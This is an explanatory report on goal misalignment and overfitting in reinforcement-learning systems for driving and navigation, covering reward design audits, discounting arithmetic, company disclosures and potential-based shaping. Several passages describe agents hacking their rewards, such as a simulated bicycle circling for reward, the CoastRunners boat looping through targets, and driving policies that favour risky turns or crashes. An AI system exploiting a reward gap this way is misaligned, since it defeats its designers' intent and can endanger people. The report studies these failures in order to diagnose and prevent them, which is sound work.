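# Goal Misalignment and Overfitting in Reinforcement-Learning Systems for Autonomous Driving and Navigation

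## How driving and navigation agents learn, and three ways they fail

Reinforcement learning trains software to make decisions by trial and error. The software, called the agent, acts in an environment, usually a simulation. After each action it receives a number, called the reward, that scores the result. Over many thousands of attempts, training changes the agent so that it collects more reward. Carmakers and robotaxi companies use the method for skills that are hard to write as rules, such as finding a gap in dense traffic. Engineers have used it to steer drones and high-altitude balloons.

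The reward only approximates what people want from a vehicle, and the simulator only approximates the places where the vehicle will drive. These gaps lead to two kinds of fault. In goal misalignment, the agent pursues something other than what its designers intended. In overfitting, it performs well under its training conditions and markedly worse under conditions the designers held back from training. Both are hard to spot in advance because an agent with either fault can score very well in training.

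### One drive, step by step

A simulated car learning to turn left across oncoming traffic might receive an observation once a second, such as its speed, the positions of nearby vehicles and the route ahead. The policy, which is the learned rule and now usually a neural network, turns that observation into an action. The simulator then advances the scene by a second, the reward function scores the step, and the loop repeats. Designers differ considerably in the observations and actions they use. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveyed about 100 papers that use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. It found observations ranging from camera images to exact positions read from the simulator, and actions ranging from raw steering and throttle to whole manoeuvres.

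Suppose the reward function gives 1 for every step in which the car advances along its route and deducts 10 for a collision, which ends the drive. These weights come from a starter reward that NVIDIA publishes for developers of driving models. The full version also deducts 5 for leaving the road and a little for straying from the path a human drove. Under a policy that waits for a gap in traffic, the car takes two steps to reach the stop line, waits for two steps and completes the turn in two more. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, and their sum, called the return, is 4.

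Most training methods maximise a discounted version of the return, in which later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward of the first step, r₁ that of the second, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, the patient drive has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0 + 0 + 0.66 + 0.59, or about 3.15. A hasty policy that takes the first gap gets rewards of 1, 1, 1, 1, for a return of 3.44. If an oncoming car hits it on the third step, its return is 1 + 0.9 − 8.1, or −6.2. The hasty policy therefore has the higher expected return whenever its chance of a collision is below about 3%. Without discounting, both successful drives return 4, so waiting is better if there is any risk of a collision. With γ at 0.99, a more common choice, the break-even point is about one crash in 300 turns, which would still be an unacceptable rate for a human driver.

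No one works out these sums for the agent in advance. In the family of methods that specialists call actor-critic, two networks learn side by side: the actor is the policy, and the critic predicts how much discounted reward is still to come from a given situation. After each step, training compares what happened with the prediction, and Delavari and colleagues give one simple form of the comparison:

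A = r + γV(next situation) − V(present situation)

V is the critic's prediction. At the stop line, a critic trained only on patient driving predicts 1.54. If the car goes at once and gets through, it earns 1 immediately and reaches a position worth another 1, discounted to 0.9. The total of 1.9 is 0.36 above the prediction, so training makes going at once slightly more probable. A crash comes out 11.5 below the prediction, so training makes going at once much less probable. When fewer than about 3% of attempts end in a crash, the many small increases outweigh the few large decreases, and the policy gradually becomes hastier.

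### Where the training experience comes from

In imitation learning, engineers record human drivers and train a policy to reproduce what they did in each situation, without using a reward function. The policy's driving resembles a human's from early on, and *Raw2Drive*, by Yang, Jia and colleagues, calls imitation the mainstream paradigm in academia and industry. Its best-known weakness is that errors compound once the policy controls the car. The recordings show the situations that competent drivers get into, so a policy that brakes slightly late puts the car in a situation no recording covers, where its next action is likely to be worse.

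A policy can also learn to rely on a cue that merely accompanies the right action, which is called causal confusion. For example, it might learn to brake because the car is already slowing, since the two usually occur together in recordings. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAD*, added reinforcement learning to address causal confusion and the gap between training on recordings and actual driving. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, write, "Demonstrations record what happened, not what should have happened." A recording contains one manoeuvre per scene, although several might have been fine, and a policy trained on it produces near-copies of that one. They drew 128 plans per scene from each of four imitation-trained planners and kept the plan that best matched human raters' preferences. All four planners still scored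 below the recorded human drive.

Reinforcement learning in simulation lets the policy experience the consequences of its own mistakes, including crashes, without hurting anyone. This requires a closed-loop simulator, in which the agent's actions change what happens next. In NVIDIA's example of an open-loop replay, the agent changes lanes, but the car in the next lane may continue along its recorded path without reacting. Simulators also introduce errors. Gao and colleagues object that images from a game engine differ from camera images and that the other cars in CARLA behave naively, so they train in three-dimensional reconstructions of real scenes. Learning from scratch is also slow, because an untrained policy almost never completes a junction and therefore almost never receives the reward for it. Designers often respond with reward shaping, which gives extra reward for behaviour they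 expect to help, such as keeping to the lane centre.

Driving agents have also trained on real roads, on a small scale. NVIDIA's *Teaching a Self-Driving Car to Follow a Lane in Under 20 Minutes* describes an early experiment by the London company Wayve in which a car learned to follow a lane on a private road. The reward was the car's speed, and an attempt ended when the safety driver took control.

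The other cars in a driving simulation can replay recordings of human drivers, but then they do not react to the car being trained. They can also follow scripts, which make them react only crudely. In self-play, copies of the policy being trained control the other cars, so the traffic becomes more skilful as the policy does, and the developer needs no human recordings. However, the copies may develop conventions about who yields to whom that human drivers do not share. The section on overfitting covers how well self-play policies cope with human traffic.

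Many recent systems use imitation first and reinforcement learning afterwards. Imitation produces a passable driver, and reinforcement learning corrects faults that show up only when the policy acts. NVIDIA's training framework AlpaGym works this way. By default it uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no critic. The policy attempts the same scene several times, and training raises the probability of attempts that score above the group's average and lowers that of the rest. The policy learns nothing from this comparison if the attempts are nearly identical, so the copying that Lu and colleagues describe does harm here too. When they made each group of 16 attempts cover eight different intentions, such as turning left or slowing down, the score on scenes held out from training rose from about 7.7 to 8.2. Their formula also penalises the policy for moving far from its imitation-trained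 starting point.

Because of this mixing, when such a system misbehaves, the fault may lie in the human recordings, the reward, the simulator or some combination, and the misbehaviour alone is rarely enough to tell which.

### Three failures at the same junction

The reward in the left-turn example above is wrong. With a penalty of 10 and a discount factor of 0.9, a policy that crashes in 2% of its turns earns more reward than one that waits. Training maximized the reward as specified, but produced a car that no designer wants. This is an example of reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way that defeats the designers' purpose.

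Now suppose the designers fix the reward formula so that it ranks every possible drive through the junction as they would. In their simulator, however, the car ahead always takes the same turn as the agent's route. Following the route and following the car therefore earn the same reward, and training favours neither. If the agent learns to follow the car, it will miss its turn on a real street when the car ahead goes straight on. It will still keep a proper distance and stop for pedestrians, but it will take its passenger to the wrong part of town. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in new conditions even though its training reward was correct. Here the result is a detour, but the same agent could also follow a car through a red light.

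A policy with a sound reward and the right goal can still fail at this turn because it lacks skill. Suppose every oncoming car in the simulator drove at 50 km/h and braked when the agent pulled out. On the real road, a car approaches at 80 km/h and does not brake. The agent heads for the correct exit but misjudges the gap. It has overfitted to the simulator's traffic, and the weakness is exposed by distribution shift, the difference between training conditions and conditions of use.

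All three failures could produce the same collision report, but engineers can tell them apart. They can first score the bad drive with the reward function. If it scores higher than the drive they wanted, the reward function is at fault. If it scores lower, the problem is in what the policy learned. They can then vary the scene by having the car in front turn left, turn right or go straight. An agent that follows that car every time has learned the wrong goal, whereas late or erratic manoeuvres suggest that it lacks skill.

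Each failure needs a different remedy. If the reward is wrong, more training tends to make the problem worse, because a more capable policy exploits the error more reliably. The developer has to change the reward formula, and the obvious change may cause new problems. With γ at 0.9, the crash penalty would have to be about 360,000 to discourage the hasty turn at crash risks as low as one in a million. If even a patient turn carries some small risk, the policy with the highest expected reward may then be one that never enters the junction. Goal misgeneralization calls for training scenes in which the car ahead leaves the agent's route, but the developer must first suspect that the car ahead had been following that route in the existing scenes. Overfitting calls for more varied traffic, a more faithful simulator or a limit on where the vehicle may operate.

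Goal misgeneralization and overfitting are harder to tell apart in real cases, because both appear under distribution shift and more varied training can help with either. A policy trained purely by imitation has no reward function to inspect, so the comparison of scores can't be used. For such a policy, causal confusion is the failure most similar to learning a wrong goal.

### Who uses reinforcement learning in late 2026

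Companies tend to describe their training in a few sentences, and what they publish shows much more clearly that they use reinforcement learning than how they use it.

The clearest account of training comes from Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in American cities. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) says that Waymo trains its driving software by reinforcement learning in a simulator, with rewards and penalties informed by a second AI system, the Critic, that evaluates driving. Waymo had earlier relied heavily on recordings of manual driving. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that a separate onboard layer, which checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic law, also incorporates reinforcement-learning techniques. In the same article, Waymo warns that without a discerning Critic, the driving software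 risks "grading its own homework". Some of that risk remains, because Waymo builds the driver, simulator and Critic on one underlying model, and a blind spot in that model could affect all three. Waymo does not list the terms of its reward in either account, explain how much of the final behaviour comes from reinforcement learning, or connect the method to its recalls, which are covered in the section on the public record.

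The evidence that Tesla uses reinforcement learning is a line in the release notes for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), its driver-assistance system. Tessie's *Version 2026.26.6.5* (2026), a third-party copy of the notes from August, lists an upgrade to "the Reinforcement Learning (RL) stage of training the FSD neural network". The wording implies that this stage already existed and that training includes other stages. The line doesn't specify the reward, the simulator or the size of the gain, which it describes only as "improvements in a wide variety of driving scenarios". Version 15 began to reach early-access users in November with a claimed 25-fold improvement in critical interventions. Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* points out that Tesla gave no baseline for this figure. The figure also cannot show what reinforcement learning contributed.

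It is unclear whether Wayve trains its current driving system with reinforcement learning. In Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*, its chief executive, Alex Kendall, described the company's first prototype as a breakthrough in reinforcement learning. Wayve (2026) now offers supervised autonomous rides with Uber in London, and an early prototype is poor evidence about a present product. *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, describes the current system as end-to-end machine learning, meaning that one learned system turns sensor data into driving decisions. A developer can train such a system by imitation, by reinforcement learning or by both.

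The Chinese carmaker Li Auto has publicly moved towards reinforcement learning, though most accounts of its products come from the trade press. 42HOW's *LI Auto i8 Launches* reports that the company concluded that imitation had limits and turned to reinforcement learning with synthetic data and simulation. According to Gasgoo's *Li Auto OTA 8.2 Update Released, Enhanced VLA Driver Model Launches*, the update that began reaching customers in January 2026 included a driving model with "behavioral reinforcement learning". In March the company presented a next-generation model, MindVLA-o1, and Internet Info Agency (2026) lists closed-loop reinforcement learning among its main features. The paper by Lu and colleagues, several of whom work at Li Auto, gives the reward in full, but it describes a research system and doesn't show what the company's cars run. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Auto China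 2026* (2026) reports that Momenta, a Chinese supplier of driving software, announced the mass-production debut of a "reinforcement learning world model" at the Beijing motor show.

NVIDIA discloses the most, but its published models are the furthest from use in cars. Its Alpamayo driving models explain their manoeuvres in words, and anyone may download their weights. NVIDIA (2026) describes three stages of training: building a dataset of driving explanations, supervised training on it, and reinforcement learning. The last stage rewards good explanations and actions that match them, and NVIDIA credits it with improving reasoning quality by 45% and the match between explanation and action by 37%. Avoiding collisions is a separate aim, which developers can pursue by running AlpaGym on the Alpamayo 1.5 model. The published models run in data centres, where they serve as teachers for smaller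 models that fit in a car. NVIDIA expects the first production vehicles with these smaller models around late 2026 or early 2027. Because the smaller models learn by copying their teachers, they could pick up a habit that a reward instilled in a teacher, even if they never went through reinforcement learning themselves.

The best-documented deployment outside cars is in balloons. Loon, an Alphabet company that closed in 2021, floated them in the stratosphere to provide internet access. Each balloon had to stay near a fixed point on the ground, but it had no engine to push it sideways and could only rise or sink into a wind blowing the right way. *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning* (Bellemare and colleagues, *Nature*, 2020) describes a controller trained in simulation, with a reward that was highest while the balloon stayed within 50 kilometres of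 that point. Wind records are patchy and forecasts are often wrong, so the team added random variation to the simulated winds to keep the policy from relying on any one version. In a 39-day test over the Pacific, the learned controller was better at staying near its target than the hand-designed one Loon had used before.

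## Reward functions that rank a crash above staying parked

At the left turn in the previous section, a crash penalty of 10 was too small to make the car wait for a gap. With the same penalty, a crash can also rank above staying parked. Without discounting, a car that makes eleven steps of progress and then hits something has a return of 11 − 10 = 1, while a car that never leaves its parking space has a return of 0.

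In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) looked for faults of this kind in published research. Their audit, first circulated in 2021, covers 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They studied 10 of these closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode, so Knox and colleagues wrote to the researchers involved. The ten papers date from 2017 to 2020 and describe research systems, so the audit is evidence about academic practice, not about the reward functions used in cars on sale.

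Knox and colleagues' audit has eight checks. They treat failure on any of the first five as a fault in the reward, and failure on the last three as a warning.

| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Extra reward for a way of driving, with no assurance that the best policy stays the same |
| 2. Wrong ranking | A higher return for a drive that people agree is worse |
| 3. Wrong risk tolerance | A break-even crash rate that people would not accept |
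| 4. Loopholes | A bad habit in the trained agent that earns it extra reward |
| 5. Missing outcomes | No term for something people care about, such as passenger comfort |
| 6. Redundant terms | Two terms that measure the same outcome |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | Adjusting the reward until the agent performs well |
| 8. Incomplete description | A paper that omits the reward, discount factor, time step or ending conditions |

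The first three checks produced the most serious findings. In the fifth, Knox and colleagues judged that all ten rewards omitted at least one important outcome, though they call this exercise highly subjective. They saw no catastrophic loopholes, perhaps because designers notice and remove the blatant ones when tuning a reward by trial and error.

### Rewarding a style of driving

The first check is based on a rule from the standard textbooks. In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox shortens it to "Specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them." Arriving, crashing and burning fuel are outcomes. Keeping to the lane centre is a way to achieve good outcomes, so rewarding it is reward shaping.

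Of the 19 papers, 13 used shaping, and two more arguably did. Their reward functions rewarded overtaking or keeping away from other vehicles, and penalized changing lanes or steering anything but straight ahead. These habits are usually sensible, but a penalty for changing lanes, for example, also discourages a car from moving away from a driver who is weaving. One paper, on a racing game, reported that its cars missed the best racing line partly because the reward encouraged them to keep returning to the middle of the track.

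A penalty for fuel use can also discourage a driver from accelerating out of danger, but Knox and colleagues argue that it differs from a reward for lane-centring once the weights are right. Fuel is a real cost, and a correctly weighted fuel term would be negligible beside the penalty for a collision. Lane-centring has no value of its own, so an agent that sacrifices other outcomes to get more of it can make the drive worse overall.

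Some shaping methods, including potential-based shaping (explained in the next section), are safe because they leave the best policy unchanged. But none of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping separated the shaping terms from the true reward or discussed whether they were safe. Most of the eight also compared their policies by measures other than return. A reader who sees frequent collisions in the results therefore cannot easily tell whether training failed to maximise the reward or the reward favoured those collisions.

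### A halfway crash against a parked car

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten reward functions; in the tenth paper's task, a collision appeared to be impossible. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return. One of those seven is for the racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. Without it, the count is six of eight.

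The reward function in the 2017 paper that introduced the CARLA simulator can rank a crash above staying parked. It gives 1 for each metre of progress and a little for gaining speed. It deducts 2 if the car moves fully into the opposite lane, but only 0.00002 for a collision that does maximum damage. On a 1 km trip, a car that crashes halfway has a return of 501, compared with 0 for a parked car and 1,003 for a car that completes the trip.

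A reward function can also produce the wrong ranking by penalizing standing still too heavily. In a 2020 paper in the audit, the reward function deducts 50 for a collision, 50 for running out of time, and a further amount at every step the car drives slower than the desired speed. The parked car has a return of about −3,711 by the six-minute time limit, while the car that crashes halfway has a return of 175. The collision penalty would have to rise from 50 to more than 3,900 to reverse the order.

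To calculate these returns, Knox and colleagues left out discounting and usually assumed a 1 km trip where a paper gave no length. The margins are so wide that other reasonable assumptions would be unlikely to change most of the rankings.

Ranking a crash above staying parked does not necessarily make the trained agent seek out crashes. Under the CARLA reward, a completed trip earns twice as much as a halfway crash, so an agent that can finish safely gets more reward by doing so. But when safe driving takes longer or is beyond the agent's skill, training does not favour stopping over carrying on and crashing.

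### From a ranking to a crash rate

A reward function can rank a successful trip above staying parked, and staying parked above a crash, yet still give a policy that sometimes crashes a higher expected return than staying parked. In his lecture, Knox gives the example of a reward under which a successful trip has a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A policy that succeeds on 90% of its trips and crashes on the other 10% has an expected return of 9 − 5 = 4, which is higher than the parked car's. The third check is therefore to calculate how often a policy can crash before its expected return falls to that of a parked car.

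Suppose a policy completes a fraction p of its trips and crashes halfway on the rest. It breaks even with the parked car when

G(idle) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash)

where G is the return of each outcome. Solving for p gives

p = [G(idle) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(crash)]

Knox and colleagues call this the indifference point. To turn it into a distance, note that the policy completes p/(1 − p) trips for every crash, and that the crashed trip adds half a trip length:

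kilometres per crash = [p/(1 − p) + 0.5] × trip length

Suppose a reward function gives 100 for completing a 1 km trip and 0 for staying parked. A crash at the halfway point gets 50 for the distance covered, minus a penalty C. If p is the probability of completing the trip, driving and staying parked have equal expected reward when 0 = 100p + (1 − p)(50 − C), so p/(1 − p) = (C − 50)/100. This ratio is the number of completed trips per crash, and adding the half kilometre driven before the crash gives a break-even rate of one crash every C/100 km. If C is below 50, even a certain crash halfway scores higher than staying parked. If C is 100, driving scores higher whenever the car averages more than 1 km per crash. To set the break-even point at one crash per 500,000 km, C must be 50 million.

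Only two of the nine reward functions ranked the halfway crash below the parked car, so only those two have a break-even crash rate, at which driving scores the same as staying parked. One of them, for crossing junctions with a blocked view, gives 1 point for success and subtracts 10 for a crash and 0.01 for each fifth of a second. A parked car loses 1 point by the 20-second limit. The break-even rate is about one crash for every five successful crossings, or one crash every 0.11 km.

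The other reward, from a system called LeTS-Drive that steers through crowds, has a penalty that grows with the square of the car's speed at impact. Knox and colleagues put its break-even point at 1.02 km per crash, the strictest in the audit. (They print a return of −515.71 for the halfway crash, but their own formula gives about −2,340, and that is the value that leads to 1.02 km.)

For comparison, they estimated how far American drivers of different ages travel between police-reported collisions. They took the distance for 16- and 17-year-olds, who crash most per kilometre, and divided it by 37 to represent a drunk driver of that age. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would score driving above staying parked for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager, which implies that the teenager crashes roughly once every 2,000 km.

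The comparison is somewhat inexact because a kilometre through a dense simulated crowd is harder than an average kilometre of American road, and a simulator counts bumps that nobody would report to the police. But to explain the gap, these differences would have to account for a factor of 2,000 in the strictest case and much more in the others.

### The agent that never moves

A practical objection to penalties in the millions is that researchers need to set lower ones for the agent to learn at all. A policy crashes constantly early in training. With C at 50 million, a policy that crashes every kilometre loses about 50 million points per kilometre, and the quickest way to avoid further losses is to stop the car. The agent then gathers no more driving experience, so it never discovers that careful driving would have earned more.

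Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen and suggest two remedies. Training can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or it can use a smaller crash penalty that rises to the full penalty in the true reward as the policy improves. In the example above, a policy that crashes every 5 km beats staying parked if C is below 500. Once it crashes only every 500 km, C can rise to just under 50,000. The smaller penalties are a temporary form of shaping, so they do not change which policy is best in the end.

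Imitation can supply the better starting policy, but that may not be enough. An imitation-trained driver that crashes every 10,000 km would still earn a lower return than a parked car for any C above 1 million. If no achievable policy is safe enough, staying parked is the correct choice under the reward, just as people choose not to drive in a storm. Knox and colleagues tested neither remedy and list a demonstration as future work.

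*DriveMind* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2025) compares its method with several baseline agents trained in CARLA. Two of these baselines received a penalty for collisions and no reward for progress. They averaged 0.37 and 0.43 km/h, covered about 5 and 15 metres per episode, and never completed a route. These results are weak evidence about the effect of large penalties, because when the only possible reward is negative, the best achievable return is 0, and a parked car gets it however small the penalty is. A fair test would reward the agent for progress and then increase the penalty in stages.

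Other baselines in the same experiment suggest that rewarding a car for driving is not enough to make it succeed reliably. One rewarded progress and overtaking as well as safety, but it averaged 1.25 km/h and also never succeeded. Another used a hand-weighted sum of terms for speed, lane-keeping, smooth steering and avoiding collisions. It drove at 21 km/h but succeeded in only 8% of episodes.

Designers also use more direct ways to keep a car moving. In the survey of CARLA research by Delavari and colleagues, eleven papers end the episode if the car stays still for too long, and some rewards deduct points for not moving. These deductions lower the parked car's return, which makes the reward function more likely to fail the second check.

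*Generative Planning for Temporally Coordinated Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) limits the collision penalty in its CARLA reward. A collision subtracts 20 points or half the reward earned so far, whichever is less, so a car that has earned 30 points loses 15. Because no single crash can erase all the reward from driving, the limit protects an agent early in training from learning to stay parked. It also guarantees that a car that earns some reward and then crashes scores higher than one that never sets off.

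Even a penalty of the right size may have little effect once training begins. Some learning methods clip each reward to a narrow range for stability. Knox gives the example of −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for reaching the goal, which would carry equal weight if clipped to between −1 and 1. Discounting also shrinks the penalty. With ten steps a second and a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty for a crash 23 seconds ahead shrinks to a tenth, and for one 46 seconds ahead to a hundredth. One paper in the audit used a factor of 0.9, which shrinks the penalty to a tenth for a crash just over two seconds ahead.

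### Tuning the reward until the agent drives

Researchers from eight of the ten closely studied papers told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum of terms, trained an agent, watched it drive and changed the weights or terms until they were satisfied. This may help explain the small crash penalties. If the car stays parked, the crash penalty is an obvious number to reduce, and the designer may never raise it afterwards.

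*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that people also design rewards by trial and error outside driving. Of the 24 practitioners surveyed, 92% had designed their latest reward this way. The paper then tests the effects of this practice in a small grid world instead of a driving simulator. Food lies in one corner and water in another, and walls block some of the paths. The agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. Its task is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without hunger. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

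In the first experiment, Booth and colleagues trained ten agents on each of 5,196 sets of these numbers and ranked the sets by how well the agents avoided hunger. Then they changed one training setting and ranked the sets again. The rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Changing the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the policy, gave a correlation of 0.11. How well a reward worked under one setting therefore barely predicted how well it would work under another.

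Changing the learning algorithm had a similar effect. Across 107 rewards, the correlation was 0.25 for one pair of algorithms and at most 0.13 for the other five. These figures are less certain because the sample is smaller. In one extreme case, a reward produced an average score of 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another.

Booth and colleagues call this overfitting the reward. The designer finds reward values that suit one algorithm and its settings, and they stop working when either changes. A driving team that replaces its learning algorithm may therefore have to redesign its reward as well. Published comparisons of algorithms are also suspect, because the reward may favour the one the researchers used while tuning it.

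In the second experiment, 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. All but one shaped the reward, although every available algorithm could learn without shaping. The intended behaviour was optimal under 83% of the final rewards when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but under only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

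Most of these errors arose because participants judged each situation separately. In all, 83% did this, giving better situations higher numbers without working out what the numbers would add up to. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. An agent at the water can collect 0.3 at almost every step by drinking forever, while an agent that sets off for the food risks becoming thirsty on the way and losing 1 per step. The best policy under this reward is therefore to stay at the water and go hungry. Driving rewards go wrong in the same way when a designer rewards moving and penalizes crashing without adding up the rewards over a whole trip.

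Booth and colleagues also counted overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and ended with one that worked in at least the easy layout. For 15 of them (68%), an earlier attempt clearly outperformed the final choice on at least one of three standard algorithms. This definition is generous, because a reward could do well on two algorithms and still count as overfitted because of the third. The study covers only one toy task, but a driving reward usually has many more than four terms, which gives its designer more opportunities to overfit.

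Designers can instead set the weights before training by deciding which outcomes are better. Knox suggests starting with the few outcomes that separate success from failure and adjusting their weights until the formula ranks outcomes, and gambles between them, as people would. He presents this as a sketch and tells his audience, "There are no best practices!" Knox and colleagues also propose expressing every term in money. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. If a kilometre of travel were worth one dollar, a death would cancel the benefit of 11.6 million km.

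Some reward terms are hard to define, even before anyone assigns them weights. If progress is the share of the route completed, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would rather use the second taxi. The first six checks also apply to rewards learned from people's ratings, which a later section covers.

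### Rewards published in 2025 and 2026

No one appears to have repeated the audit on newer work, but several recent research papers disclose enough of their reward functions to allow rough versions of the second and third checks. The results below compare only the main reward terms, and the papers are not a representative sample.

Crash penalties are still about the size of the reward for one or a few trips. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and subtracts 0.75 for a collision. A crash that ends the trip therefore ranks below staying parked. But the simulation lets cars continue after a collision, so a car that hits something once and then reaches the goal has a return of 0.25, which is higher than a parked car's.

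*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives a reward of 25 for arriving and deducts 10 for hitting a vehicle or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Under these terms, a policy breaks even with three arrivals for every five pedestrians or cyclists it hits, and a further reward for progress reduces the number of arrivals needed. This calculation covers only the reward, and safe reinforcement learning methods often limit risk through a separate constraint, which can be much stricter.

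Two papers from 2026 have larger penalties. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) deducts 500 for a collision and gives 200 for reaching the goal, so on those two terms alone, one crash cancels the reward for two and a half completed routes. It also deducts points for departing from a target speed, which penalizes standing still. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) gives 1 for reaching the goal and, for a collision, deducts a random weight between 0 and 3 plus a tenth of the car's speed. At the highest weight, if speed is in metres per second, a crash at 10 m/s cancels the reward for four successful trips.

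Random weights of this kind complicate the check because some of the drivers are reckless by design. Sisask et al. (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, vary the weights to fill the simulation with different kinds of driver, and they give each agent most of its own weights as inputs. The most cautious setting is therefore a fairer test. In that setting, a crash at 10 m/s subtracts 2 points and each waypoint the car reaches along its route adds 0.25, so a car that passes nine waypoints before such a crash still ranks above one that never moved.

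Progress has been clearest on reward shaping. *CaRL* (2025) replaces the usual sum of many reward terms with one, the share of the route completed. Breaking a softer rule, such as the speed limit, reduces that reward by a percentage, and a collision ends the episode. With larger training batches, this simple reward produced better driving than a complex one from earlier work. It does less to ensure that a crash ranks below staying parked. If ending the episode is the only penalty for a collision, a car that crashes halfway keeps the reward for half the route and so scores higher than a parked car, which earns nothing.

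*Beyond Policy Support* (October 2026), a paper on learning from recorded driving data, comes closer to fixing this problem. It scores driving in 3.2-second segments. A collision replaces the whole segment's reward with −5, so the car loses any reward for progress it made before the crash in that segment. Within a segment, a crash therefore ranks below standing still. Over a longer drive, a crash can still rank above staying parked, because earlier segments keep their rewards. If progress can earn the full 1 point per step, a perfect segment earns about 27 points, more than five times the crash penalty.

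Most researchers still use the older pattern. The most common terms in Delavari and colleagues' survey were collision penalties, speed control and distance from the lane centre. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) likewise adds up terms for progress, speed, lane position and how the episode ends. Its progress and speed terms overlap, which is the redundancy described in the sixth check.

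## How agents exploit gaps in their rewards

Even when a reward function looks reasonable, an agent may find a way to collect reward that the designers did not foresee. In one of the earliest recorded cases, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point, collecting reward on the part of each circle that took it towards the goal.

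OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar loop in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most players try to finish the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that an agent trained to score highly would also race well. Their agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the course, yet on average it scored 20% more than human players.

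Randløv and Alstrøm wrote the faulty reward themselves, whereas OpenAI used a score that the game's makers had designed for human players. The score didn't need to reward finishing the race because human players already want to finish, but an agent trained only on the score has no other incentive to do so.

### Why circling pays, and a repair

Suppose a bicycle starts 40 metres from its goal and covers 10 metres per step. It gets a reward of 1 for every step that brings it closer, nothing for a step away, and another 10 for arriving, which ends the episode. Riding straight to the goal takes four steps and has a return of 14. The bicycle could instead repeat a loop of two steps forward and two steps back, which earns 2 and leaves it where it started. After eight loops the return is 16, more than the direct ride earns.

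Discounting does not remove the problem. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, circling forever has a discounted return of about 50, and the direct ride about 14. A reward of 50 for arriving would make the direct ride the better option, but with γ at 0.999 the reward would have to be about 500.

The obvious correction is to deduct 1 for each step away from the goal. Without discounting, a lap then earns 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the two gains count slightly more than the two later losses, so each lap still earns about 0.04.

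Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of shaping that closes the gap completely. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher where the agent seems better placed. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a drive of T steps, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is

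[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel. The last term is zero too, because γᵀ shrinks it to zero if the drive goes on forever, and the designer sets the potential of the finished state to zero if the drive ends. The shaping therefore adds −Φ(s₀) to the return of every policy. Since Φ(s₀) is the same whatever the agent does next, this cannot change which policy is best.

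For the bicycle, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal in tens of metres, so the potential is −4 at the start and 0 at the goal. The total shaping reward is then exactly 4 whether the agent circles forever or rides straight to the goal. The only difference is the reward for arriving, which the direct ride also earns.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, go through the proof one action at a time. Shaping lowers the long-run value of every action in situation s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action remains the best. The values under any policy shift in the same way, so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

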